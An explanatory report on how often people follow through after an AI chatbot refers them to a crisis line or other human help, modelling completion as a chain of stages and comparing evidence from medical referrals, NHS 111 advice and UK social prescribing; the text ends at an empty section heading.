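# Do people follow through when an AI refers them to human help?

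## What counts as following through on a referral

AI chatbots often make referrals, which are recommendations to contact someone outside the conversation, such as a doctor about a worrying symptom. They now nearly always refer users who mention suicidal thoughts to help, such as a crisis line. Evaluations and laws mostly focus on whether chatbots make these referrals, and few studies have followed users afterwards to see whether they reached anyone.

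Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, received such a referral in the months before she died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on a chat log of nearly 1,800 pages, she had used a prompt from Reddit to set up ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry. She told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing. ChatGPT answered with a six-step plan that advised her to see a therapist and consider medication. At the end of the second step, under emergency contacts, it gave 988, the call and text number for the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. It is unclear whether she ever used the number.

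The number could have helped Rottenberg only if she had noticed it, decided to use it, called or texted, gotten an answer, and then told a stranger what she had told ChatGPT. She might have had to do it again the next week. People can drop out at any of these steps, and for different reasons.

### From the reply to a real exchange

A user may not notice a referral in the first place. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points." This is a parent's guess about one reader, but it concerns layout, which developers control.

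The decision to act is harder to influence, because people have often turned to the chatbot to avoid the step it recommends. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. People had turned to AI because they could not get to a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. A phone number helps with access but does little to ease that fear. The respondents came through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so the study cannot establish how common each reason is. In Britain, the charity Mind found in a July 2026 survey that 60% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year had done so instead of more formal support. Ajmani and colleagues are more hopeful about this behaviour,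 because they see turning to a chatbot as a form of seeking help that signals some willingness to take a further step.

Smaller doubts also get in the way at this point. A help page from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, answers questions about crisis lines, including whether the call costs money, whether talking to a helpline makes any difference, and what to do if "I'm not in a crisis."

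Trying is a separate stage from deciding. Someone may decide at two in the morning to call a clinic that opens at nine, then change their mind by nine. If they do try, getting through depends more on the service than on the person, and rewording a chatbot's reply would not start treatment for someone stuck on a waiting list. Samaritans (2026), the British crisis charity, notes that more than half a million people had a referral to the National Health Service's talking therapies in 2025 and never reached the top of the waiting list.

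The next stage is a real exchange, which should count only if it touches on the reason for the referral. Rottenberg was already seeing a therapist when ChatGPT advised her to seek professional support, so by attendance alone she had followed the advice. But her therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

A person has completed a referral, or followed through on it, once they have had a real exchange with the human or service it named. Returning needs to be counted separately, because one call may be all that someone wants from a crisis line, whereas a course of therapy has barely begun after one session. Ajmani and colleagues cite research across several settings in which the most common number of therapy sessions attended was one.

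One could object that this standard is too strict. Ajmani and colleagues propose instead that a responsible AI response to a crisis should make the user more prepared to take a positive action and de-escalate any harmful one. A user who ignores 988 and wakes a flatmate would meet that standard, but would be recorded as a failure in a count of calls to 988. However, a person can feel more prepared to talk and still tell nobody. Completion is a narrower measure than preparedness, but someone can check it. Completing a referral also doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for callers, which is the main reason to care whether people call, but a particular call can still go badly.

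### Signposting, direct referral and warm handoff

How much of this work the person has to do depends on the kind of handoff. Signposting, which some writers call a cold referral or a cold handoff, means giving contact details and leaving the person to act on them. ChatGPT's mention of 988 was signposting. So is Anthropic's banner in Claude, which shows helplines from ThroughLine, an organisation that keeps a verified network of services across more than 170 countries. The banner may make the number easier to notice, but the user still has to do everything else.

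In a direct referral, the referrer passes the person's details to a service, with consent, and the service contacts them. The person doesn't have to make the call, but they do have to answer one from an unfamiliar number. ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, comes close to this. A user names an adult in advance, the adult accepts, and OpenAI may notify that adult if the user later seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Unlike in an ordinary direct referral, the user agrees before the crisis, perhaps long before, and the message goes to a friend or relative who can check in but has no other service to offer.

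In a warm handoff, the referrer introduces the person to the next helper live before leaving, as when a nurse walks a patient down the corridor to meet the counsellor. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, suggested something similar for chatbots to NPR, with a trained human joining the conversation partway through. Trying to reach help and getting through would then happen at the same time if a human is free, though the person can still decline.

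### The completion rate as a product

A completion rate is the number of completed referrals divided by a stated starting group. Since nobody reaches a later stage without passing the earlier ones, the rate among everyone shown a referral is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(completes) = P(notices) × P(tries | notices) × P(gets through | tries) × P(real exchange | gets through)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(tries | notices) is the share who try among those who noticed. Deciding and trying share a factor because other people can't observe a decision. A survey of people's intentions could split the factor in two.

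This is the chain rule of probability. It holds whether or not the stages are independent, but every factor must describe the same people. A crisis line may know what share of its callers get an answer, though most of those callers may have found the number themselves. Multiplying that share by a chatbot's click rate may therefore give a figure that doesn't describe any actual group of people.

In an invented example, a chatbot shows a crisis line number to 1,000 people. Half of them notice it, 40% of those try it, 80% of those get through, and 90% of those have a real exchange. The completion rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 14.4%, so 856 of the 1,000 people never have the conversation that the referral was for, even though none of the four rates looks very low on its own.

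| Stage (all figures invented) | Share who pass | People left of 1,000 | Completion rate if ten points more passed | Completion rate if everyone passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 50% | 500 | 17.3% | 28.8% |
| Tries | 40% | 200 | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Gets through | 80% | 160 | 16.2% | 18.0% |
| Real exchange | 90% | 144 | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Perfecting the stage that passes the smallest share of people raises the overall rate the most. If a stage passes a share *p* of the people who reach it, perfecting that stage multiplies the overall rate by 1/*p*. In this example, that is a factor of 2.5 for trying and about 1.1 for the exchange itself. A designer who instead chose the stage that loses the most people could pick the wrong one. Getting everyone who notices to try would raise the rate to 36%, while perfecting the layout so that everyone notices would raise it to only 28.8%, even though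 noticing loses 500 people and trying loses 300.

That arithmetic holds the other factors fixed, but in practice they change. Suppose a redesign makes all 1,000 people notice the number, but the 500 who would otherwise have missed it are less interested and try it at half the old rate. Then 300 people try instead of 400, and completion is 21.6% instead of 28.8%. More callers can also lengthen the queue. And some stages should never reach 100%. Someone who was only quoting a song lyric is sensible not to ring a crisis line, so some of the drop at the trying stage may not be a failure. The weakest stage is therefore the first one to examine, and usually, but not always, the one to spend money on.

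### Stating the starting group

The same 144 people are 14.4% of those who were shown the number, 28.8% of those who noticed it, 72% of those who tried it and 90% of those who got through. A company could truthfully report any of the four as its completion rate, so readers can't compare two rates without knowing which group each is a percentage of. A click-based rate leaves out everyone who ignored the link, and a rate that a helpline computes from its own records leaves out everyone who hung up in the queue.

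A British poll shows how easily readers can lose track of which group a percentage describes. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that, among people who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 21% got useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, including signposting to helplines. Rebecca Henrys, reporting for the broadcaster LBC, put that group of users at 37% of the 2,000 people polled, so the 21% is about 8% of everyone polled. Many of the chatbot users presumably had no suicidal thoughts, so the 21% is not the share of people with such thoughts who got a helpline number. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone called a helpline.

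Software can count accounts and devices more easily than people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (December 2026) points out that a reported audience of 1.2 billion a week may count some people more than once, because one person can have several accounts, devices and browser cookies. A referral study that counted accounts would have the same problem. Someone who saw the number to call on a work laptop and again on a phone, under separate accounts, and then called once would count as one success and one failure.

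### How many people this concerns

The usual figure for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent," and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated at the time that, with 800 million users, this meant 1.2 million people a week.

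OpenAI attached caveats that matter if this group is used as a denominator. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can shift the estimate substantially, and OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially. OpenAI also has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the group includes many people who were never at risk, the completion rate will look poor even when everyone who needed a human found one.

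No newer estimate has replaced the 0.15% share. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) give neither a new estimate nor a count of users who went on to reach help. NPR still used the 0.15% in 2026, applying it to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The audience has since grown to more than 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. If the share has stayed the same, the disputed count of 1.2 billion users would mean 1.8 million people a week. Even with NPR's lower figure, if all of these users saw a referral, each percentage point of completion would amount to 13,500 people a week.

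Chatbots refer people to more than crisis lines. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI published a model reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply suggested contacting a mental health professional, talking to a trusted friend or family member, seeing a doctor if the thoughts continued to be frightening, and texting 988. A user who only phones a sister has followed one of those suggestions, and anyone measuring follow-through has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a success. Chatbots also refer people to legal and debt advisers, where the stages are the same but timing matters more. For example, a tenant who reaches a housing lawyer the day after an eviction hearing has had a real exchange, but too late to get help with the hearing.

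## How often patients complete ordinary medical referrals

Unlike a chatbot, a family doctor who makes a referral usually knows the patient, can examine them, and often has staff who can book the appointment. Even so, many of these referrals don't end in a visit. In two large US health systems, only 35% and 54% of specialist referrals led to a visit that appeared in the system's own records. Researchers who could see visits wherever they took place, or who asked the patients, have found completion rates of roughly 80% or more. The rates differ partly because researchers counted visits differently and partly because some appointments were harder to get.

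### Referrals to specialists

The 35% comes from *Closing the Referral Loop* (2018), by Patel, Schettini and colleagues, who used electronic records to follow 103,737 attempts to schedule a referral. The referrals went from one large primary care network to 20 busy specialties in the year to June 2016. Of these attempts, 36,072 (34.8%) led to a documented visit. Another 38.9% had no appointment date, and the remaining 26% or so had a date but no documented visit.

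About 61% of referral attempts got a date, and about 57% of those with a date ended in a documented visit. Although the attendance rate was slightly lower, more attempts failed at scheduling because all of them had to go through that stage first. Completion would have risen to about 57% if every attempt had got a date and the attendance rate had stayed the same, or to about 61% if everyone with a date had attended.

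*Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* (Erfani, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a higher completion rate at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The study examined 247,187 referrals that doctors in the same hospital group made to 39 of its clinics in 2022. Of these, the clinics scheduled 69.2% and patients completed 54.1%. Patients completed about 78% of the scheduled referrals, and two thirds of the incomplete referrals had never been scheduled.

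Erfani and colleagues could not tell whether patients had gone to a clinic outside the hospital group, so a patient who found a specialist closer to home looked the same in their records as one who gave up.

Dutch researchers got round this problem because nearly all specialist care in the Netherlands goes through health insurers. *Compliance with referrals to medical specialist care* (van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues, 2016) matched 48,784 referrals by general practitioners (GPs) to claims from all Dutch insurers. In 86.6% of cases, the patient received care from the right kind of specialist within half a year. Some of the difference from Boston is probably real, since basic insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands, though adults at the time still paid the first €150 to €165 of their costs. The figure may also be a little high, because the researchers could match only 80% of referrals,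 and the unmatched patients more often lived in deprived urban areas, where completion was lower. The study also left out psychiatry, so the figure is a poor guide to mental health referrals.

Surveys also give high completion rates. *Specialty Referral Completion Among Primary Care Patients* (Forrest, Shadmi and colleagues, 2007) reports on a survey of 776 referred patients across 30 US states, and their doctors, at the time of the referral and three months later. The patients' answers put completion at 83.0% and the doctors' at 79.2%. Those rates are close, but doctors and patients often disagreed about the same case. The kappa statistic was only 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. If both rates describe the same patients, doctors and patients agreed in about 80% of cases, against 69% expected by chance, so for roughly one patient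 in five, one of them was wrong about whether the visit had happened.

Completion rates can also differ widely between specialties. Bongers, Crotty and colleagues measured completion within three months at a health system in the US Midwest before and after it centralised its scheduling. Before the change, patients completed 87.3% of referrals to cardiology but only 54.2% of those to gastroenterology. Completion also varies by type of provider. *No Roadblocks* (2026) describes a mobile primary care programme that made 1,475 referrals, about half of them to specialists and most of the others for tests or social care. The programme classed 67.6% as completed. Most of the rest, 26.8% of all referrals, had been approved or authorised but not completed.

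A chatbot's referral is also remote, and results for remote referrals from human clinicians are mixed. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported on a study of tests and referrals for conditions where a missed diagnosis would be dangerous. Within the intended time, patients completed 43% of those ordered in a telehealth visit, 58% of those ordered in person, and 57% of those ordered without any visit. Distance alone therefore can't explain the lower telehealth rate, and the patients in each group may have differed in other ways.

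### Mental health care after an emergency

Patients leaving an emergency department after a suicide attempt are a closer comparison for people who have just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. In *Treatment Engagement* (2010), Lizardi and Stanley reviewed research published up to 2008 and found that between 11% and 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or dropped out of it very quickly. Up to 60% attended no more than a week of treatment after leaving the emergency department.

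These figures combine people who never went with people who went once or twice and stopped. The second group completed the referral, so the share who never went must be lower than 60%. Of those who attended, 38% were no longer in outpatient treatment after three months, and 73% were not in treatment after a year.

Later studies that counted any attendance have found higher rates. A randomised trial, *An emergency department intervention for linking pediatric suicidal patients*, enrolled 181 suicidal young people aged 10 to 18 at two emergency departments between 2003 and 2005. Among those who got usual care from staff with some extra training, 76% had attended outpatient mental health treatment by about two months after discharge. The other group, which also got a family therapy session and follow-up calls, reached 92%. Children often have a parent who can book the appointment and drive them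 there, so even 76% may be too high an estimate for adults living alone.

Attendance at the first appointment may also depend on where the hospital sends people. *Cost of acute hospital treatment and initial aftercare for hospital-presenting self-harm* (2026) uses unpublished data on 68 people treated for self-harm in Irish hospitals. Attendance was 95.0% at hospital outpatient departments, 91.7% at GPs, 87.0% at community mental health teams, 66.7% at private counselling and 50.0% at addiction services. These services averaged fewer than 14 people each, so the gap between GPs and addiction services could reflect just a few patients.

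Larger numbers come from US health plans, which report follow-up using a standard measure for insurers set by the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA). NCQA's *Follow-Up After Emergency Department Visit for Mental Illness (FUM)* defines it as the percentage of emergency visits for mental illness or self-harm after which the person received a mental health service. Plans calculate it at 7 days and at 30 days. Trillium Health Resources, one such plan, reports 2025 rates of 40.5% at 7 days and 63.3% at 30 days in its *FUM Tip Sheet*. A check at 7 days would therefore have missed more than a third of the follow-ups that took place within 30 days.

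Patients in Vermont's Medicaid programme, which is public insurance for people on low incomes, did much better. *Follow Up After ED Visit for Mental Illness within 7 Days*, from the Department of Vermont Health Access, gives a rate of 66.8% for 2024. In Washington State, *Primary Care Follow-Up After Mental Health and Substance Use Emergency Department Visits* (Staloff, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 15% of Medicaid patients had follow-up for the same condition after an emergency visit. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Washington study counted only follow-up in primary care, so it would miss a patient who saw a psychiatrist instead, whereas Vermont would count that patient. The Washington study also included emergency visits for drug and alcohol problems.

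The NCQA measure has the opposite weakness for studying referrals. It counts a patient who keeps a standing appointment with their existing therapist as followed up, even if the hospital made no referral.

Reaching a service once may also change little in the long run. *Patterns in health service use* (2026) tracked 4,668 people who came to a Melbourne emergency department after self-harm between 2012 and 2019. Their contact with health services rose briefly, but 68.7% then returned to their previous pattern of use.

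### Advice from a telephone triage line

A telephone triage line is perhaps the most like a chatbot of these settings. People who call NHS 111, England's line for urgent but non-emergency medical problems, speak to a stranger who usually has no clinical training. The call handler asks a set of questions and tells the caller where to go, but can also send an ambulance or book some appointments, which most chatbots can't do. Whether callers follow the advice depends heavily on what they are told to do.

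Two studies of linked health records found very different rates of NHS 111 callers following advice to go to an emergency department. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) covered calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017. Of the 241,174 callers who got this advice, 68.6% went to a major emergency department within 48 hours, nearly all of them within four hours. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) covered London calls over almost the same years and found that 43% of 89,205 callers followed the same advice.

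The definitions probably account for much of this difference. Nakubulwa and colleagues set no fixed time limit, but they counted advice as followed only if the caller used the recommended service next. Someone who rang an out-of-hours GP before going to the emergency department would count as following the advice in Yorkshire but not in London. In a larger set of 137,897 London calls, 42% of callers told to attend an emergency department went there first. Another 22% first used a GP service, an urgent care centre, a minor injuries unit or a walk-in centre. In total, about 65% reached a clinician of some kind.

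Advice to see a GP or another community service has the lowest rate, at 35% of 433,963 London callers, but this figure is very uncertain. The GP contacts in the data are labelled out-of-hours, so the records may miss people who saw their own GP the next morning. The records show no further contact with any service for 54% of callers given this advice. If all of them had seen their own GP, the true rate would be 89%. Callers who rang during working hours also appeared to follow advice less often than those who rang at other times (42% against 52%), as expected if daytime GP visits were missing.

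Callers seem most likely to follow NHS 111's advice when it is to stay at home, which requires no action. In London, 81% of the 156,246 callers who got this advice had no further contact with a service about the same problem. This figure is weak evidence of whether people complete referrals, and including these calls raises the overall rate at which London callers followed advice from 41% to 49%. In Yorkshire, 18.2% of callers in the stay-at-home group went to an emergency department within 48 hours, though that group also included people who had hung up before getting any advice. Of the callers told to seek primary or community care, 8.5% went to an emergency department instead.

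Some of the people who ignored the advice may have been right to. Of the Yorkshire callers who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had told them to stay at home or seek primary care, 36.7% were admitted to hospital. Some may have got worse after the call, but a service that counted every departure from its advice as a failure would include these patients' visits.

Surveys again give higher rates than records. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite a postal survey in which more than 80% of NHS 111 users said they had followed the advice. They also cite an Australian survey in which 94.0% of patients said they had followed the advice of a GP on a helpline, but only 86.8% described doing what the GP had written down. Some of them had presumably followed the advice as they remembered it, which is one reason surveys give higher rates.

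In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) found that people calling about children in Yorkshire and the Humber followed advice more reliably when it came from a clinically trained adviser. These advisers were also more accurate, so families may have been responding to better advice as much as to the adviser's training.

All the London figures are limited because the advice was missing from the records in about two thirds of cases, and nobody knows whether those callers behaved in the same way as the others.

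### Losses from the system and losses from the person

It would help to know how many people don't complete a referral because they decide against it, and how many because of obstacles in the health system. When a referral never gets an appointment date, the system may have failed to schedule it, but sometimes the patient was supposed to book the appointment.

Fernández, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Delayed Specialty Follow-Up After a Primary Care Visit*, interviewed 30 US patients whose referrals had stalled. Half had gone to their doctor with chest pain and had not had a heart stress test within 28 days. The others had a worrying patch of skin and had not seen a dermatologist within 90 days. Patients described long waits on hold and confusing instructions to make some calls themselves and wait for others. One thought the doctor would book the appointment and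 only later learned that the patient had to.

Some patients concluded that the test couldn't be urgent because nobody had booked it straight away. These cases involve both kinds of loss, since the patients decided not to hurry because of the booking process. All 30 patients interviewed had a late or missed visit, so we can't tell from the interviews how many other people faced the same obstacles and still attended.

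In Forrest and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons patients gave for not completing a referral were a lack of time and a belief that the problem had gone away. Patients may lack time partly because the clinic only opens during working hours, and a patient whose problem really has gone away may be right not to go.

A service that contacts patients itself can more clearly identify why referrals are not completed. *Evaluation of an intermediate minor oral surgery service in Plymouth, England* (2026) reports the outcomes of all 1,165 referrals the service received over three years. The service treated 89% of the patients, and on average it offered an appointment 4.3 days after receiving the referral. Another 7% failed to attend, cancelled or declined treatment. Most of the remaining 4% no longer needed the treatment or were unsuitable for it, and the provider cancelled on only one person.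 These figures exclude any referrals that were lost before reaching the service.

A missed appointment can mean that the patient cancelled or that they didn't appear. *Referral and Activity in Specialist Psycho‐Oncology Services* (2026) reports both rates for 18 psychological services for cancer patients in England and Scotland. On average, patients cancelled 12.9% of appointments and missed another 8.1% without telling the service. Someone who cancels may still want help, and the service could offer them another date.

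Long waits make patients less likely to attend. Bohnhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Unscheduled Referrals and Unattended Appointments After Pediatric Subspecialty Referral*, found that the odds of a child attending were about half as high when the appointment was 8 to 14 days after the referral as when it was within a week. Odds are the number who attend divided by the number who don't, so if 80% of children with appointments within a week attended, about 66% of those with appointments in the second week would. Two weeks would be a short wait in many health systems. *Clocking Injustice* (2025) reports an average wait of 40.9 days across 10.4 million specialist referrals of US military veterans between 2018 and 2022.

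Services with shorter waits tend to see a larger share of the people referred to them, although other things often change at the same time. In *Virtual Delivery of Early Psychosis Care* (2026), the average wait for a first consultation fell from 18.3 to 12.6 days after the service introduced virtual care, and attendance rose from 77.1% to 84.1%. But more of the later patients came from hospital wards, which could also have affected attendance.

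Differences by insurance more clearly reflect the health system than patients' interest in seeing a doctor. After Erfani and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education, language, other illnesses and several further differences between patients, the odds of completing a referral were still 29% lower for patients on Medicaid than for those with commercial insurance. If 55% of commercially insured patients completed a referral, about 46% of otherwise similar Medicaid patients would. The gap was smaller for patients in the hospital group's own Medicaid plan than for those in other Medicaid plans, which may not have covered the clinics they needed. Patients' interest in seeing a doctor probably doesn't vary enough between Medicaid plans to explain that difference.

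Changes to booking can recover some of these losses. A child development clinic replaced its paper intake form with a phone call and raised completion to 85% within two months, according to *Improving Referral Adherence in a Developmental/Behavioral Clinic* (2026). Results were less consistent for centralised scheduling. In Bongers and colleagues' study, overall completion rose from 63.7% to 69.9% with centralised scheduling, but nearly all of the improvement was in gastroenterology, and completion in cardiology fell from 87.3% to 78.6%.

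When a chatbot tells someone to see a dermatologist, the person still faces all of these obstacles, and the chatbot usually doesn't book the appointment. People therefore probably complete a chatbot's referrals less often than a doctor's. The rates for doctors' referrals are a less reliable guide to crisis lines, which need no appointment or insurance, so more depends on whether the person decides to call and whether someone answers.

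### Rates on comparable terms

Except for the two health plan rates, each rate below is a share of everyone who got the referral or advice, including people who never got an appointment. The health plan rates are shares of emergency visits, whether or not anyone made a referral. The rates exclude advice to stay at home because following it doesn't involve contacting a service.

| Source | Starting group | Time allowed | How completion was known | Rate |
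|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 103,737 attempts to schedule a specialist referral | Referrals from July 2015 to June 2016 | Health system's records | 34.8% |
| Erfani and colleagues | 247,187 specialist referrals within one hospital group | Referrals from 2022 | Hospital's records | 54.1% |
| Bongers and colleagues | Referrals to four specialties, before centralised scheduling | 3 months | Health system's records | 63.7% |
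| Forrest and colleagues | 776 patients referred to specialists | 3 months | Patients' own reports | 83.0% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 48,784 Dutch specialist referrals, without psychiatry | 6 months | Claims to all insurers | 86.6% |
| *An emergency department intervention for linking pediatric suicidal patients* | Suicidal young people in the usual-care group | About 2 months | Follow-up assessment | 76% |
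| Trillium Health Resources | Emergency visits for mental illness or self-harm | 7 days; 30 days | Standard health plan measure | 40.5%; 63.3% |
| Department of Vermont Health Access | Emergency visits for mental illness or self-harm | 7 days | Standard health plan measure | 66.8% |
| Lewis and colleagues | 241,174 callers told to go to an emergency department | 48 hours | Linked hospital records | 68.6% |
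| Nakubulwa and colleagues | 89,205 callers told to go to an emergency department | No fixed limit, but must be the next service used | Linked urgent care records | 43% |
| Nakubulwa and colleagues | 433,963 callers told to see a GP or community service | No fixed limit, but must be the next service used | Linked urgent care records, which may miss daytime GP visits | 35% |

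## How often people reach community services through UK social prescribing

Social prescribing lets British GPs refer patients to help outside medicine, such as a walking group, a debt adviser or a befriending service. A chatbot may suggest the same kinds of help to a user who is lonely or short of money. About 90% of referrals lead to some contact with a link worker, who helps patients find and reach a suitable service. Only about 38% lead to a recorded onward referral, and no national dataset shows how many of those patients then go to the service. In four local projects with usable counts, roughly 21% to 49% of the people originally referred reached an activity or service.

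### From the GP to the activity

A GP or another professional suggests social prescribing, and the patient agrees to a referral. A link worker then contacts the patient, usually by phone, and asks about problems that a doctor has little time for, such as debt, housing or loneliness. They agree a plan, and the patient goes to an activity or an adviser, typically at a charity or community group. *Patient uptake and adherence to social prescribing* (Pescheny, Randhawa and Pappas, 2018) reports interviews with patients and staff in Luton, where link workers met patients at the GP surgery and could refer them for up to 12 free sessions.

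Social prescribing involves two referrals. The GP refers the patient directly to a link worker, who then refers them to a community service such as a walking group. For this second referral, the link worker may do anything from handing over a printed sheet to going along with the patient. A patient who has a proper conversation with the link worker has completed the GP's referral, even if they never go to the walking group.

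*National roll-out of social prescribing in England's primary care system* (Bu, Burton and colleagues) estimates that GPs in England referred 1.3 million patients to social prescribing in 2023. The original target was 900,000 by 2023–24. *Inequalities in referrals to social prescribing from primary care in England* (Agboraw, Wilding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main national funding scheme paid for more than 3,390 full-time link worker posts by June 2025. If those posts had handled all the 2023 referrals, each would have taken on about 380 people in a year, or more than seven a week. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different years. In the National Academy for Social Prescribing's *SPLW survey report 2025* (2025), about one link worker in five reported a caseload of 300 or more a year.

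Most patients who are offered social prescribing accept it. In GP records, Bu and colleagues found that refusals fell from 22% in 2019 to 12% in 2023. In a survey of 7,283 people aged 50 and over in England, 435 of the 495 who reported a referral (88%) had accepted it (Fancourt and Steptoe, 2025, *Can social prescribing reach patients most in need?*).

Agboraw and colleagues found a lower rate. Of the 515,892 patients whose records showed an offer of social prescribing between July 2019 and March 2024, 77.7% also had a recorded referral. Some of the difference may come from the earlier years, when more people refused, and some from patients whose records show an offer but neither a referral nor a refusal. Even 77.7% may be too high, because GP practices had a financial incentive to record referrals but not offers, and may have left out many offers that didn't lead to a referral.

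That incentive also makes the number of referrals a doubtful measure of how many people wanted help. Referrals jumped in March 2021, which *Changes in healthcare use and cost associated with referrals to social prescribing* attributes to a likely rush before a payment deadline. Agboraw and colleagues removed one practice from their data because it had recorded more than 17,000 referrals in one day.

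### Completion in local projects

The best-known attendance figures come from *Social prescribing* (Bickerdike, Booth and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 15 evaluations of UK projects with link workers. Seven evaluations reported how many people attended a first appointment with the link worker, with rates ranging from 50% in Dundee to 79% in Avon. Together, the seven projects saw 1,615 of the 2,297 people referred, or 70%, but nearly two thirds of those people came from one service in Hackney, London. Without Hackney, the rate is 63%. The Avon rate comes from a randomised trial whose participants had already agreed to take part, so it may be higher than in an ordinary service.

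Bickerdike and colleagues give a range of 58% to 100% for attendance at later activities, based on the only two evaluations that they say reported it. Multiplying the lowest rates for the two steps gives 29% for completing both (0.50 × 0.58), and multiplying the highest gives 79% (0.79 × 1.00).

This calculation assumes that rates from different projects can describe the same group of people. It also assumes that everyone who saw a link worker got an onward referral, which was far from true in Dundee. Of the 123 people referred there, 61 saw the link worker, who sent 26 of them to an activity. All 26 went, which is the source of the 100%, but they were only 21% of the people first referred. The calculation needs a third factor:

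P(reaches an activity) = P(sees link worker) × P(gets onward referral | sees link worker) × P(attends | gets onward referral)

Bickerdike and colleagues also list attendance counts for projects in Hackney and in Keynsham, a town near Bristol, so four projects have a figure for the whole path from referral to community service.

| Project | Referred to a link worker | Saw the link worker | Attended an activity or service | Share of everyone referred |
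|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 123 | 61 | 26 | 21% |
| North London | 255 | 151 | About 88 | 34% |
| Keynsham | 90 | Not reported | 42 | 47% |
| Hackney | 1,466 | 1,089 | 712 | 49% |

All of these rates are uncertain. The north London figure applies the 58% to everyone who saw a link worker, but the project followed up only 75 people, and the others may have attended less often. In Dundee, the link worker made 119 referrals to community services, so the count of 26 people may leave out some who went to an adviser rather than an activity. Hackney's service offered its own short-term counselling, so some of its 712 people may not have needed to approach another organisation. Bickerdike and colleagues rated the evaluations as having a high risk of bias. All four projects also predate the national programme, which began in 2019.

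A Scottish exercise scheme had better records and a higher attendance rate. *Gender Differences in Uptake, Adherence and Experiences* used the scheme's own attendance data and found that 114 of 136 participants (83.8%) came to at least one session, after a median wait of 44 days from referral. But they had all joined a research study, so they were probably keener than the average patient. Of the 120 people who answered a survey at 12 weeks, only 47.5% had attended eight or more sessions.

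### What national records show

The newer datasets are far larger but don't record attendance. Bu, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Equal, equitable or exacerbating inequalities*, analysed 201,037 cases from 2017 to 2022 in Access Elemental, software that link workers across the UK use to track referrals. About 90% of cases had at least one contact with a link worker, compared with 50% to 79% in the older projects.

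Much of that difference may come from what counts as a contact. The older projects counted people who attended an appointment, whereas a contact in Access Elemental can be a letter or a phone message. Link workers marked 11.5% of contacts as unsuccessful, and for another 56.9% the outcome was unclear. Only 6.3% took place face to face. So some of the 90% probably never had a real exchange with the link worker. But about half of the cases without contact were still open, so a link worker might have reached those people later.

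Link workers prescribed at least one activity or service in 38.3% of cases. The data don't show whether people went, although the study's abstract describes this figure as the share of referrals that led to someone receiving help. If 58% to 100% of the people given a prescription went, as in north London and Dundee, 22% to 38% of all cases ended with a visit. This range is lower than the 29% to 79% from the simpler calculation because it includes people who never got an onward referral. It still depends on attendance rates from two small, old projects and on link workers having recorded every prescription.

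More recent data show similar results for younger people. In *Social prescribing for children and young people in the UK*, Bone, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 52,585 people aged 4 to 25, using records up to August 2025. Of these, 88% had at least one contact with a link worker and 34% had an onward referral. Link workers also recorded signposting for 13%. Where they logged their time, they spent a median of 38 minutes on each case, including all calls and messages.

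It is unclear why so few cases lead to an onward referral. In Bu and colleagues' 2024 study, about 63% of people referred for help with work, education or skills got a prescription, compared with about 31% of those referred for mental health and 29% for problems such as loneliness. The researchers suspect a shortage of suitable services, since free employment support is widely available and over 90% of prescriptions were for something free. The gap could also arise because talking to the link worker may partly meet a lonely person's needs but doesn't replace the help a jobseeker needs to find work.

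A little evidence suggests that the link worker alone may be enough for some people. In *The impact of social prescribing on well-being outcomes in a nationwide analysis*, Bu, Hayes and colleagues found that patients' life satisfaction rose by 1.57 points on a 0-to-10 scale over an average of two and a half months. Among those with a recorded onward referral, it rose only slightly more, by 1.69 points. However, the study had no comparison group, so people might have improved anyway, and some of the other patients may have had unrecorded onward referrals.

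Few studies separate people who refuse from people who can't take part. *A retrospective observational study of characteristics and outcomes of older patients* does so for 370 people referred to a hospital's social prescribing programme. A link worker agreed an activity with 56.8% of them and only signposted another 14.1%. A further 11.9% declined, and 17.3% couldn't take part for reasons such as worsening health or living outside the area. In an older and sicker group, a low completion rate may therefore be a poor measure of how willing people are.

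### Why attendance is so hard to count

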